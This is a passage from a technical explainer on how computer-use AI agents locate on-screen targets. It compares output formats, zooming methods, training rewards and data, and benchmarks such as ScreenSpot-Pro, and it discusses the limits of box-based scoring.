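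Google's Gemini models give locations as grid coordinates, which the developer's software must convert to pixels. Browserless, a company that runs browsers for automated programs, says that omitting this conversion is the most common mistake when developers move a program from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to Gemini. Its guide gives the grid's range as 0 to 1,000, while Orgo, which provides virtual computers for agents, gives 0 to 999. Confusing the two ranges matters little because it moves a click by at most 4 pixels on a 4K screen.

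Coordinates can also be mismatched when the formula is correct. When a screenshot exceeds Claude's size limit, Anthropic's servers shrink it before the model receives it, but the developer's software still treats the model's coordinates as positions in the original. Anthropic calls this the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions and advises developers to shrink the screenshot themselves, then scale the coordinates back up.

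A model's test score can depend heavily on the output format. Fu and colleagues asked 17 models for the same clicks in four formats and found that a single model's accuracy could differ by 30 to 50 percentage points between formats. The gap was even larger for GPT-6-Luna, which hit 82% of targets when it wrote pixel coordinates and 3% when it gave them through a tool call. The model and the screenshots were the same, so poor vision can't explain the difference. A general-purpose model's low grounding score may therefore mean only that the testers asked for the wrong format.

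### Choosing from numbered candidates

Instead of writing coordinates, a model can choose from numbered regions. In Set-of-Mark, a method from 2023, separate software finds regions in the image and draws a number on each. The model answers with a number, and the software looks up the position. OmniParser, from 2024, applies this idea to screens, with a detector trained to find and describe interface elements. The model chooses from a list, as text-based agents did with the accessibility tree, but this list comes from the screenshot and doesn't depend on the developer's labels.

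This helped models that could barely ground on their own. GPT-4o alone scored 0.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and adding the second version of OmniParser raised that to 39.5%. The combined system scored 56.8% on text but only 11.6% on icons. Text is easier to detect and to match with an instruction, whereas an icon has to be found and then described correctly.

Precision here depends on the detector's rectangles, so rounding is not a concern. As with the accessibility tree, the model can't choose an element that is missing from the list. Fu and colleagues show a case where Set-of-Mark didn't number the requested toolbar button.

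### Pointing with attention

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Actor*, let the model point at the image directly. Where the coordinates would normally go, it outputs a special token. An added part of the network, the action head, compares this token with every visual token of the screenshot and gives each one a share of attention:

aᵢ = exp(z · zᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(z · zⱼ / √d)

Here *z* is the list of numbers that represents the special token, *zᵢ* is the list for visual token *i*, and *d* is the length of each list. The product *z · zᵢ* is large when the two match well, and the division makes the shares add up to 1. During training, every visual token that the target overlaps counts as correct. If a button overlaps six of them, each should receive a sixth of the attention. Unlike SeeClick's loss, this doesn't favour the exact centre.

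The attention map often contains several plausible places, so GUI-Actor can add a verifier, a small vision-language model trained to check clicks. The software draws a red circle at the place with the most attention, and the verifier estimates the probability that the marked place fits the instruction. If the probability is below a threshold (95% on ScreenSpot-Pro), the software tries the next place, up to 20 in total.

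Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, GUI-Actor, this way and compared it with one that learned to write coordinates from the same data. GUI-Actor scored 88.3% on ScreenSpot, compared with 85.1% for the coordinate-writing model. On ScreenSpot-Pro, it scored 40.7%, compared with 15.6%, and the verifier raised its score to 44.2%. GUI-Actor gave the verifier distinct locations to choose from. When the coordinate-writing model answered the same question several times, its points were usually almost identical, so extra attempts added little.

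In another experiment, the team left the base model unchanged and trained only the new parts, about 100 million parameters. This version scored 73.5% on ScreenSpot, compared with 55.3% for the base model writing coordinates. As with ShowUI, the base model evidently contained more information about the screen than it could output as coordinates.

The size of the visual tokens limits GUI-Actor's precision. In its base model, each token covers 28 by 28 pixels of the processed image. If a 24-pixel icon is centred on the corner where four tokens meet, all four count as correct in training, although the icon fills only 18% of their combined area. A click at the centre of any of them would miss the icon, because each centre is 14 pixels from the corner horizontally and vertically, and the icon extends only 12.

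### Predicting where a click would work

*Seg2Click* (2026) produces a finer map. It predicts a mask, which marks every pixel where a click should carry out the instruction. With the Qwen3.5 models, each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels, and an added decoder gives each of those 1,024 pixels its own score. The rest follows a fixed rule:

1. The software keeps the pixels with a score of at least 0.5.
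2. It finds the largest connected area among them.
3. It clicks the average position of the pixels in that area.

Training requires only the usual rectangles. The decoder learns to give high scores inside the target's rectangle and low scores everywhere else.

*Seg2Click* also contains the closest comparison of the three kinds of output. It trained the same small base model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on the same data to write coordinates, to use GUI-Actor's attention and to predict a mask.

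| Output | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates as text | 86.5% | 88.9% | 42.8% |
| Attention (GUI-Actor, no verifier) | 87.3% | 89.5% | 39.4% |
| Mask (Seg2Click) | 87.4% | 89.9% | 44.3% |

The mask did best, but its lead over plain text on ScreenSpot-Pro was only 24 clicks out of 1,581. It also had more trainable parameters, and only one model was trained per method, so some of the difference could be chance. GUI-Actor, which had previously led text coordinates by 25 points, trailed them by 3. This is probably because newer base models have already learned to write coordinates well, so an alternative has less to add. Written coordinates therefore look like less of a handicap than they did in 2025.

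Small targets remain difficult even when a model scores every pixel. The largest Seg2Click model, with 9 billion parameters, scored 55.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro overall, but only 23.2% on targets covering at most 0.01% of the screen, such as the 24-pixel icon on a 4K screen. Seg2Click processes at most 5.7 megapixels, so that icon shrinks to about 20 pixels, and its details still reach the decoder through tokens that are each 32 pixels across.

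When Seg2Click fails, the mask may spread onto a neighbouring element. In one example, it covers several paragraph alignment buttons, and its average position lies on the wrong one. Seg2Click has no second check to catch this. It is fast, however, because the model runs once and the mask adds only about 40 to 65 milliseconds.

### Cropping around the first guess

Zooming in tackles the coarse image and the coarse numbers together. Park, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *R-VLM*, applied it to SeeClick. The model first predicts a rectangle around the target. The software then crops an area with the same centre, typically five times as wide and five times as high, enlarges it and asks the model again. Finally, it converts the answer back to the full screen:

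x = x₀ + u × (crop width / displayed width)

*x₀* is the left edge of the crop on the original screen, and *u* is the horizontal position in the enlarged image. The vertical position works the same way.

For the 24-pixel icon, a first rectangle of the right size gives a crop of 120 by 120 pixels. At SeeClick's input size of 448 by 448, the icon is now 90 pixels wide instead of 2.8. Two-decimal coordinates are also precise enough now, because 1% of the crop's width is only 1.2 screen pixels. But if the first rectangle is more than 48 pixels off horizontally or vertically, part of the icon falls outside the crop.

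The second look raised SeeClick's score on ScreenSpot from 53.4% to 61.7% without further training. Training on zoomed images, with a loss that gives partial credit for nearly correct rectangles, raised it to 66.3%. Accuracy on desktop icons rose most, from 30.0% to 52.8%. UGround, which already received more detailed images, improved only from 73.3% to 75.1%, and its accuracy on phone text fell by 3 points.

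The second look nearly doubled the time per example, from 1.4 to 2.7 seconds. Going from two looks to four doubled the time again but added only 1.1 points. One reason is that zooming further can't help if the crop excludes the target. Park and colleagues found that the first crop had missed the target in 24% of R-VLM's remaining failures on text and 39% of those on icons.

*Zoom in, Click out* (2025) warns that, without a good stopping rule, a system that keeps zooming can also lose small icons or produce crops so magnified that they no longer resemble anything in the model's training data.

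### Letting the model choose each crop

GUI-Lens changes who selects the crop. Instead of guessing a click and zooming in around it, the model chooses which region to look at next. The region only has to contain the target, which is easier than hitting it. The method works with general-purpose models and requires no training:

1. Text recognition software and an element detector list what they find, with positions. The model receives this list as a set of hints, so it can still click something that the detector missed.
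2. The model either proposes a region to enlarge or asks to make the final click.
3. The software marks the proposed region or point on the image and asks the same model whether it fits the instruction. If the model rejects it, the search restarts from the full screen.

Most models could make up to eight crops, although 95% of examples in a full run with GPT-5.5 ended within four crops. The table shows the results on ScreenSpot-Pro and the largest image each model received.

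| Model | Largest image (megapixels) | Direct click | With GUI-Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.65 | 7.5% | 69.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6.21 | 18.3% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.81 | 26.6% | 72.9% |
| MiniMax-M3.1 | 4.07 | 45.9% | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.25 | 57.4% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.24 | 74.8% | 87.9% |

Gemma's score rose 9.3-fold, mainly because it started so low. Gemma received 4K screenshots at less than a tenth of their original pixel count. GPT-5.5 could accept them at full resolution and still gained 13 points.

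Choosing the crop freely also worked better than zooming in around a click. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ZoomClick, the method from *Zoom in, Click out*, reached 58.6%, 14 points below GUI-Lens. On OSWorld-G, which uses ordinary desktop screenshots, ZoomClick did worse than a direct click with all three models that Fu and colleagues tried, so a zoom in the wrong place can evidently turn a correct click into a miss. GLM-5.3-Flash's score fell from 68.0% to 43.5% with ZoomClick but rose to 85.3% with GUI-Lens.

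The crops contribute more than the other two components. On a sample of 300 examples, GPT-5.5 lost 10.4 points without them, 1.7 without the checks and 1.0 without the hints. The weaker DeepSeek model lost 61.7 points without crops, falling to 10.0%. That drop probably overstates the value of the crops. The same model scored 26.6% on the full test when it simply clicked, so something else in the reduced version must have hurt it.

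### Which models gain from zooming

Fu and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the gain from a few cheap tests. Their formula, averaged over all examples, is:

gain = 0.31 × (C − D) × K + (1 − D) × (0.16 × R + 0.17 × (1 − b))

*D* is the share of direct clicks that hit the target. *C* is the share for which the target lies within a window centred on the click and half as wide and half as high as the screen, so *C − D* measures near misses. *K* is how often the model recognises the target among enlarged candidates, *R* grows with the amount of reasoning the model writes, and *b* rises from 0 to 1 with the size of the images it accepts. For DeepSeek-V4.1, D = 0.22, C = 0.78, K = 0.78, R = 2.72 and b = 0.22. Near misses contribute about 14 points and the rest of the formula about 44. The total of 58 matches the team's measurement.

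The team predicted each model's gain from data on the other models, with an average error of 3.3 points. Reasoning was the most important factor, but its effect is hard to separate from that of general ability, because there were only eight models and two of the weakest wrote almost no reasoning.

GUI-Lens did not help the two GPT-6 models in the study, which had little room to improve. GPT-6.1-Sol hit 96 of the 100 targets directly and 95 with GUI-Lens, while GPT-6-Luna went from 82 to 80. With GUI-Lens, GPT-6.1-Sol hit two small targets it had previously missed, but missed three it had previously hit. In those three cases, the final step picked a lookalike in the enlarged crop, such as the original file instead of its copy. When a model already receives every pixel of the screenshot, the context lost by cropping may matter more than the added detail.

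### Precision, missed targets and cost

The methods differ mainly in what limits their precision, what happens when they miss the target early on, and how often they must run a model.

| Method | What limits precision | If the first stage misses the target | Model runs per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates as text | Image detail and number of digits | No second chance | One |
| Numbered candidates | The detector's rectangles | The model can't select it | One, plus the detector |
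| GUI-Actor | Size of a visual token | The verifier can try other places | One, plus up to 20 short checks |
| Seg2Click | Image detail and the mask's edges | No second chance | One |
| R-VLM | Image detail in the crop | The second look can't find it | Two |
| GUI-Lens | Image detail in the last crop | A rejected crop restarts the search | Several, and about twice as many with checks |

GUI-Lens has the highest scores, but it also uses much larger models, so comparing its 87.9% with Seg2Click's 55.2% doesn't show which method is better. GUI-Lens can also be limited to fewer steps to save time. With at most two crops and no checks, GPT-5.5 still scored 10.3 points higher than with a direct click and took only 27% longer.

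### How current products zoom

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation describes a zoom action that lets Claude request a rectangle of the screen at full resolution, for instance to read a file name that is illegible in the smaller screenshot. The current version of the tool enables zooming by default. It also removes the separate setting for the display size, which was one of the places where a wrong number would shift every click. Coordinates now always refer to the screenshot that the developer's software returns.

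Claude's zoom helps it identify a tiny button, but Claude still has to work out the click's coordinates in the full screenshot itself. In R-VLM and GUI-Lens, by contrast, the model points at the enlarged image and software calculates the position on the screen.

OpenAI's models can avoid much of the problem by accepting larger images. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-6.1-Sol takes images of up to 30.7 megapixels, almost four times as many pixels as a 4K screenshot. However, larger images make the input longer. At 32 by 32 pixels per token, a 4K screenshot becomes about 8,160 visual tokens, compared with SeeClick's 256.

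Anthropic tried two simpler methods, cutting screenshots into tiles and drawing a coordinate grid over them, but neither reliably improved Claude's clicks. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* builds a similar aid into the model itself, using special tokens that mark known positions like the gridlines on a map. The model can then work out a location from a nearby marker, which is meant to help on screens larger than those in its training data. Anthropic advises developers who control the software an agent operates to make the buttons bigger or have the agent use the keyboard.

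## Training data and rewards for grounding

SeeClick learned to place clicks by imitating one annotated answer per example, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Since 2025, many teams have added reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several clicks and training makes the successful ones more likely. Other teams have focused on improving the training data, because neither method works well with wrong or repetitive examples.

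### One accepted answer among thousands

Suppose a Save button is 80 pixels wide and 30 pixels high. A click on any of its 2,400 pixels works, but supervised training treats only one as correct, usually the centre.

As with SeeClick, the loss does not directly account for distance. If the target's centre is at 440, a model that writes 940 may incur no more loss than one that writes 439, although the first click lands 500 pixels from the centre and the second only one.

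In *GTA1*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch is why supervised models often do poorly on crowded, high-resolution screens. They trained their model with a reward that depends only on whether the click hits the target.

### Rewarding any click inside the box

GTA1 uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes *N* answers for one screenshot and instruction.
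2. The software gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 if the point lies inside the annotated rectangle, and 0 if it doesn't.
3. It turns each reward into an advantage, *A*, which measures how much better the answer was than the group's average.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A limit on the size of each change keeps the training stable.

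The advantage of answer *n* is:

Aₙ = (rₙ − mean of all rewards) / standard deviation of all rewards

If two of eight clicks hit the button, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each hit gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each miss gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. If seven of the eight clicks hit, each hit gets only +0.38 and the single miss gets −2.65. Each click with the rarer outcome therefore has a stronger effect on the model. Two hits at opposite ends of the button get the same advantage, so the reward doesn't push the model towards the exact centre.

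Animations and slow rendering can misalign a recorded rectangle with the button on the screenshot, and training would then reward clicks that miss the button. Yang and colleagues therefore ran OmniParser's element detector on each screenshot and discarded examples whose rectangle didn't match any detected element closely enough. Even when the rectangle is correct, the model gets no reward for clicking a different button that does the same thing.

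The team also tested two common additional rewards, one for writing out reasoning before clicking and the other for drawing an accurate rectangle around the target.

| Reward | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-V2 | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click inside the box | 50.1% | 92.4% | 67.7% |
| Click and reasoning | 46.9% | 93.2% | 67.0% |
| Click and rectangle | 42.2% | 89.2% | 59.2% |
| All three | 44.5% | 89.3% | 59.9% |

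The simplest reward did best on two of the three tests. Rewarding the rectangle hurt most, perhaps because it again requires precision that a click doesn't need. In a separate experiment with a model trained on AndroidControl, reasoning left grounding about the same but raised task success on AndroidWorld, a live environment, from 39% to 44%. There the model also received the overall goal and its earlier actions, so it had more to reason about than a button's position.

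### When every attempt misses

If all eight clicks miss, or all eight hit, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the example. If a model has a 2% chance of hitting a tiny icon, and its attempts are independent, the probability that all eight miss is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. The real figure may be higher, because a model's repeated answers are often almost identical. The model therefore learns least from the hardest targets, where it most needs to improve.

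One remedy is to choose examples of suitable difficulty. In *POINTS-GUI-G*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had their model attempt each task eight times and kept only tasks with a success rate between 0% and 75%. This saves computation but can't help with a target the model never hits.

### Partial credit for near misses

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-G2*, instead give partial credit for a near miss. Their reward follows a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve that is highest at the centre of the target:

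reward = exp(−½ × [(dx / σx)² + (dy / σy)²])

*dx* and *dy* are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre. *σx* and *σy*, which set how quickly the reward falls, are half the target's width and half its height. The reward therefore falls more slowly with distance for large buttons than for small icons.

For the 80-pixel Save button, *σx* is 40. At the right height, the Gaussian reward is 1 for a click at the centre, 0.61 at the right edge, 0.32 at 60 pixels from the centre and 0.04 at 100 pixels. If all eight clicks miss, two of them 60 pixels from the centre and six 100 pixels away, the binary reward gives no signal. The Gaussian reward gives the two closer clicks an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, the same advantages the binary reward would give if the closer two had hit.

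GUI-G2 predicts a rectangle and clicks its centre, so Tang and colleagues add a second reward for how well the predicted rectangle matches the target in size and position. A rectangle with the right centre but twice the right width earns 0.89 out of 1 for this second reward.

The model scored 93.3% on ScreenSpot-V2 with both parts of the reward, compared with 87.4% for the best binary reward. Removing the size-and-position part lowered the score to 92.1%, and removing the distance part lowered it to 90.2%. Using the same curve for targets of all sizes gave 87.8%. A version that applied the Gaussian reward only to hits and gave every miss zero scored 4.9 points lower than the full method, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the credit for near misses.

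But the binary reward may have done unusually badly in this experiment. Tang and colleagues list the base model at 88.8% before this training, so the binary version ended up slightly worse than the base model. GTA1's 7-billion-parameter model reached 92.4% on the same test with a binary reward, and it beat GUI-G2 on ScreenSpot-Pro by 50.1% to 47.5%. The two projects used different starting models and data, so this doesn't settle which reward is better, but it does show that a binary reward can work well. The Gaussian reward also has a drawback in principle, because it again scores the centre higher than other points that work just as well.

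### What happens on unfamiliar apps

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* and found that they performed about equally well. The team built HyperTrack, a collection of 16,080 recorded tasks in 674 Chinese Android apps, and trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on it with each reward. The Gaussian reward applied only to clicks, which make up 69% of the training steps.

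Their training method may explain why partial credit added so little. It replaces groups whose answers all earn the same reward, so all-miss groups don't take up space in an update. It also draws 16 answers per question instead of eight. If each attempt has a 10% chance of hitting, all eight miss 43% of the time, but all 16 miss only 19% of the time. The reward also covers the choice of action type, so answers in a group can earn different rewards even when every click misses.

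In the main experiment, Qu and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with supervised learning and, separately, with reinforcement learning. They used subsets that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 recorded tasks, as well as the full training set of 13,555. With both methods, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling raised accuracy by a similar amount. Going from 4,096 tasks to 8,192 therefore helped about as much as going from 16 to 32, but required 256 times as many new recordings.

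Reinforcement learning did better than supervised training at every size. Its lead was modest on tasks like those in training and much larger on apps the model had never seen. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts how often the model gives answers it can already produce, while supervised training teaches it to reproduce the exact answers recorded in particular apps. The scores cover whole actions, including typed text and scroll directions, so better grounding may account for only part of the lead.

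### Millions of synthetic examples

Either method needs screenshots with known target positions, which are expensive to label by hand. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, generated 4 million examples by breaking interfaces down into three kinds of parts:

- Icons came from public code repositories, websites and the files of installed programs. For many of them, the file name or the surrounding code hints at what the icon means.
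- Components are working controls such as sliders and date pickers. A language model rewrote sample code from standard design libraries for new purposes, for example turning a slider into an air-conditioning control. A browser then displayed the result and reported exactly where each element was.
- Layouts came from design templates for whole apps and from screenshots of agents at work.

The JEDI dataset includes descriptions by GPT-4o and Claude of what interface elements look like and do. After training on JEDI and several other sources, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 27.6% to 39.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 31.4% to 54.1% on OSWorld-G. These gains can't all be attributed to JEDI, because the other sources included almost 1.5 million examples from the JEDI team's own annotators.

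A separate test with a smaller model isolates JEDI's effect better. The team trained it on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the data, with the same number of training steps each time. Accuracy kept rising as the data grew, with no sign of levelling off. Results fluctuated when the team increased only one of the three kinds of data, while increasing all three together gave steadier gains.

The figure of 4 million overstates how varied the data is. About 2.3 million of the examples are layout examples, which come from only about 8,000 screenshots, or nearly 300 per screenshot.

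JEDI also has 2.7 million impossible requests, made by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots. The team used 5% of them, and these examples taught the model little about when to refuse. The trained model correctly rejected only four (7.4%) of the 54 OSWorld-G instructions for elements that aren't on the screen.

A smaller but more varied collection can work very well. *GroundGUI* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced ScreenRef, which has 633,000 instructions for 586,000 screenshots, or about one each. More than half come from tutorial videos. For these, software finds moments when a small part of the screen changes and saves the frames from before and after. One model infers what the person in the video did, and another locates the target in the earlier frame. If the second model's confidence is below 95%, a third model locates the target instead, and the software discards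 the example if that model's confidence is also too low.

Supervised training alone on ScreenRef, an open dataset, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 49.9% to 62.4%. Two other open datasets, ScaleCUA and GroundCUA, raised it from the same baseline to 52.8% and 58.5%, respectively. With good data, learning to imitate a single point took this model well past GTA1-7B's 50.1%, though a single point may be a poor training signal in theory.

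### A teacher that can see the answer

After supervised training, *GroundGUI* adds two more stages, which use 12,000 further examples. The first is distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from the probabilities that another, the teacher, assigns to each token. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model, but its screenshot has the target marked and its prompt gives the target's position.

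The student generates coordinates from the ordinary screenshot, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. If the student starts to write 940 for a button at 440, the teacher can give a higher probability to 4 as the first digit, so the student gets a useful signal even when all its clicks miss. The loss gives the hundreds digit three times the weight of the units digit and the tens digit twice the weight, so an error of hundreds of pixels counts more than an error of one.

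The second stage is reinforcement learning with a point-in-box reward. Each answer's training signal is its own reward minus the average reward of the other answers. If two of eight answers hit, each hit gets 1 − 1/7, or +0.86, and each miss gets 0 − 2/7, or −0.29. If all eight miss, the signal is again zero, which is why the team put distillation first.

| Training after the supervised stage | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | Average of five tests |
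|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 62.4% | 64.9% | 68.0% |
| Distillation only | 95.0% | 62.6% | 65.1% | 69.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 95.0% | 63.4% | 64.0% | 68.9% |
| More supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 95.0% | 62.8% | 63.8% | 69.1% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 95.2% | 63.9% | 65.4% | 69.9% |

Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best on all five tests, but by small margins. On ScreenSpot-Pro, it beat reinforcement learning alone by about eight clicks out of 1,581. Its largest gain over the supervised model was 4.0 points on UI-Vision, a desktop test. That test shares a source with the 12,000 extra examples, although the team removed identical screenshots. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the new data added 12.5 points, and the two later stages together added 1.5.

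### Learning from agreement

Du, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, found a way to improve a model without any annotated targets. The model answers the same question 64 times, with some randomness. Each answer adds one vote to every pixel inside the rectangle the model outputs, or inside a 50-pixel square around the point if it outputs a point instead. The final answer is the largest area with the most votes.

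On ScreenSpot-V2, voting raised accuracy by 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points for three models that output rectangles, but by at most 1.0 for four that output a single point. Voting also requires 64 answers for every click. Du and colleagues therefore used the votes as a reward during training, so that the model could later answer only once per click. The reward for an answer is the average number of votes per pixel in its area, divided by the highest number of votes for any pixel on the screen.

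Training on the screenshots and instructions of ScreenSpot-V2, without the correct answers, raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on that test from 80.1% to 85.1%. The model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro, whose screenshots were not part of the training, also rose from 20.2% to 24.7%, so it had learned more than the answers to particular questions. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which had already been trained extensively on screens, gained less than one percentage point on each test.

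Agreement is a good guide when errors scatter and correct answers cluster, but it fails when the model repeats the same mistake. Suppose six of eight answers draw the same rectangle around the wrong icon and two draw one around the right icon. The wrong answers each get a reward of 6/6, or 1, and the correct ones get 2/6, or 0.33. Under GRPO, the wrong answers then have an advantage of +0.58 and the correct ones −1.73. This is exactly the reverse of what annotated targets would give, so training makes the model more consistent and more often wrong.

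Lookalike icons can cause this, and so can a scaling error that shifts every click by the same amount. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the model already being able to recognise the target to some extent. It can correct imprecise answers, but not answers unrelated to any valid element.

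## What counts as a correct click

Most of the grounding scores given so far rest on the box rule. An annotator draws a rectangle around the target element, and a click at (*x*, *y*) is correct if it lies inside:

left edge ≤ x ≤ right edge, and top edge ≤ y ≤ bottom edge

The model gets one click per example, and box accuracy is the share of examples in which that click hits the target's rectangle. Clicks on the boundary count as hits, as *Seg2Click* specifies. A click one pixel outside the rectangle counts as a miss, just like a click on the far side of the screen or an answer with no readable coordinates.

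The rule is easy to apply because it needs only a screenshot and the four numbers that define the rectangle. The rectangle stands in for the area where a click would do what the user wants, but it doesn't always match that area.

### Five tests

ScreenSpot, which Cheng and colleagues introduced with SeeClick, has more than 600 screenshots and 1,272 instructions. *SE-GA* (2026) describes ScreenSpot's screenshots as typical of daily use on iOS, Android, macOS, Windows and the web. Each target is labeled as text or an icon, so researchers can score the two separately.

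ScreenSpot-V2 is a corrected version of ScreenSpot with the same number of samples. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao et al., 2026) reports that ScreenSpot-V2's makers re-annotated 11.3% of the samples, or about 144, to fix wrong boxes and ambiguous instructions. The test has become easy for current models. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion parameters scores 97.5%, missing about 32 samples.

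ScreenSpot-Pro is harder because its targets are tiny. The benchmark has 1,581 tasks in 23 professional applications, such as design and programming software, and the average target covers less than 0.1% of the screen, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. SeeClick scores 1.1% on it and ShowUI scores 7.7%. Xie and colleagues, who built the JEDI dataset, object that the benchmark's extreme resolutions are rare in ordinary use.

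The OSWorld-G test uses screenshots at 720p and 1080p from agents' attempts at desktop tasks. Its difficulty comes from the instructions. One is to place the cursor between a word and a number, and another is to close the top notification bar on a screen with several similar close buttons. Annotators spent about half an hour on each of the 564 examples and tried the answers in the real software. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* lists Qwen3-VL-32B at 81.2% on examples that involve matching text, but 61.1% on those that need fine control, such as sliders and text cursors.

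OSWorld-G also has a second set of instructions, OSWorld-G-Refined, which rephrases each request so that the model needs no knowledge of the software. This brings the test closer to pure grounding. With the original instructions, a model that can locate buttons can still fail because it doesn't know which one adds a filter.

UI-Vision covers desktop software. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) explains that the benchmark also tests layout and choosing actions. Its grounding part has 5,479 instructions of three kinds. Basic instructions name the element, functional ones describe what it does, and spatial ones describe its position relative to other elements. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 43.6% on the basic instructions and 42.9% on the functional ones, but only 22.3% on the spatial ones.

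### The best scores at the end of 2026

More developers have published recent results on ScreenSpot-Pro than on any other test. In the table, a direct answer means the model receives the whole screenshot once, though it may reason at length before answering.

| System | Reported | Direct answer | With zoom or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Small open models* | | | |
| UI-Venus-1.5-2B | February 2026 | 57.7% | – |
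| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | February 2026 | 68.4% | – |
| Qwen-UI-Agent-4B | July 2026 | 67.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent-27B | July 2026 | 76.6% | 81.5% |
| GroundCascade (32B and 8B models) | November 2026 | – | 85.3% |
| *Frontier models* | | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | June 2026 | 79.3% | 93.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 87.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 76.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 92.7% | – |

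The figures for the smallest models come from *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026), and those for the two GPT models come from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Qwen-UI-Agent-27B is level with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a small specialised model can match a frontier model only one generation old. GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points higher than both.

The tools in Anthropic's test are a cropping tool and a container where the model can run Python on the image file. They raised Mythos Preview's score by 13.7 points and Mythos 5's by 3.4. Image size probably explains much of the difference, because Mythos Preview received screenshots at most 1,568 pixels wide, or 41% of the width of a 4K screen, while Mythos 5 received screenshots up to 2,576 pixels wide. But image size can't explain why Mythos Preview, the older model, scored higher than Mythos 5 when both had tools.

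*GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady, 2026) leads the test's official leaderboard. In its system, one model predicts a click point from the full screenshot, then another from a crop around the first. If the two points differ by at most 1% of the screen's width and height, the software accepts the one from the crop. Otherwise it runs a second model, and if the predictions still conflict, it gets one last prediction from a crop that contains all the candidates. Disagreement was a useful warning sign. The first model's prediction from the crop was wrong in 40.3% of the 390 cases that went on to the second model, compared with 9.8% of the other 1,191.

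A score depends on both the model and the procedure used to run it. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 55.4% to 75.9% by having the model examine selected areas more closely, without changing its parameters.

Scores also depend on which instructions researchers count. GroundCascade scores 88.4% on OSWorld-G-Refined and Qwen-UI-Agent-27B scores 78.5%, but the real gap may be less than two points. Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady left out the 54 instructions whose target isn't on the screen. Their system got 451 of the remaining 510 right, which would be 80.0% of all 564. If Qwen-UI-Agent's score covers all 564, its roughly 443 correct answers could be as much as 86.8% of the 510.

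GroundCascade scores 72.2% on UI-Vision, and Qwen-UI-Agent-27B scores 70.0%. UI-Vision is the hardest of the five tests for these systems, although its screens are less extreme than ScreenSpot-Pro's. Grounding scores are becoming scarce for the newest frontier models. For example, the benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, from November 2026, lists OSWorld 2.1, a test of longer computer tasks, but not ScreenSpot-Pro.

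### Clicks that the box rule gets wrong

Suppose a form has a small checkbox with the label "Send me updates" beside it, and the annotator draws the rectangle around only the checkbox. On most websites, clicking the word "updates" also ticks the checkbox, but under the box rule that click counts as a miss.

The same happens when two links lead to one page. An online shop usually shows a picture of each product above its name, and both open the product's page. The annotator has to pick one as the target, so a model told to open the product scores zero if it clicks the other, even though it has done what the user asked.

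The rule can also be too generous. A rectangle around a round button includes four corners outside the button, which make up 21% of the rectangle's area. A click there counts as correct even if it has no effect.

The rule assumes that every instruction has exactly one correct region, but many interfaces offer several ways to do the same thing. More careful annotation wouldn't help, because these rectangles are all labelled correctly.

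### Grading a click by its effect

Yuan and colleagues propose to compare effects instead of positions. Let *o(s, p)* be what happens when someone clicks point *p* while the interface is in state *s*. The target outcome, *o_b*, is the most common effect of clicks inside the annotated box *b*, leaving out clicks that do nothing. A click is outcome-correct if it has that same effect, so the full set of correct points is:

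E(s, b) = {p : o(s, p) = o_b}

The box rule uses *b* in place of *E(s, b)*, so it misjudges points that are in only one of them, such as the checkbox's label or the unresponsive corner of the round button's box.

To find these points, the team wrote a program, which they call a probe, that clicks on a live web page and records what happens:

1. It moves the pointer to the location, waits 120 milliseconds and records the state of the page.
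2. It clicks, waits for the page to settle and records the state again.
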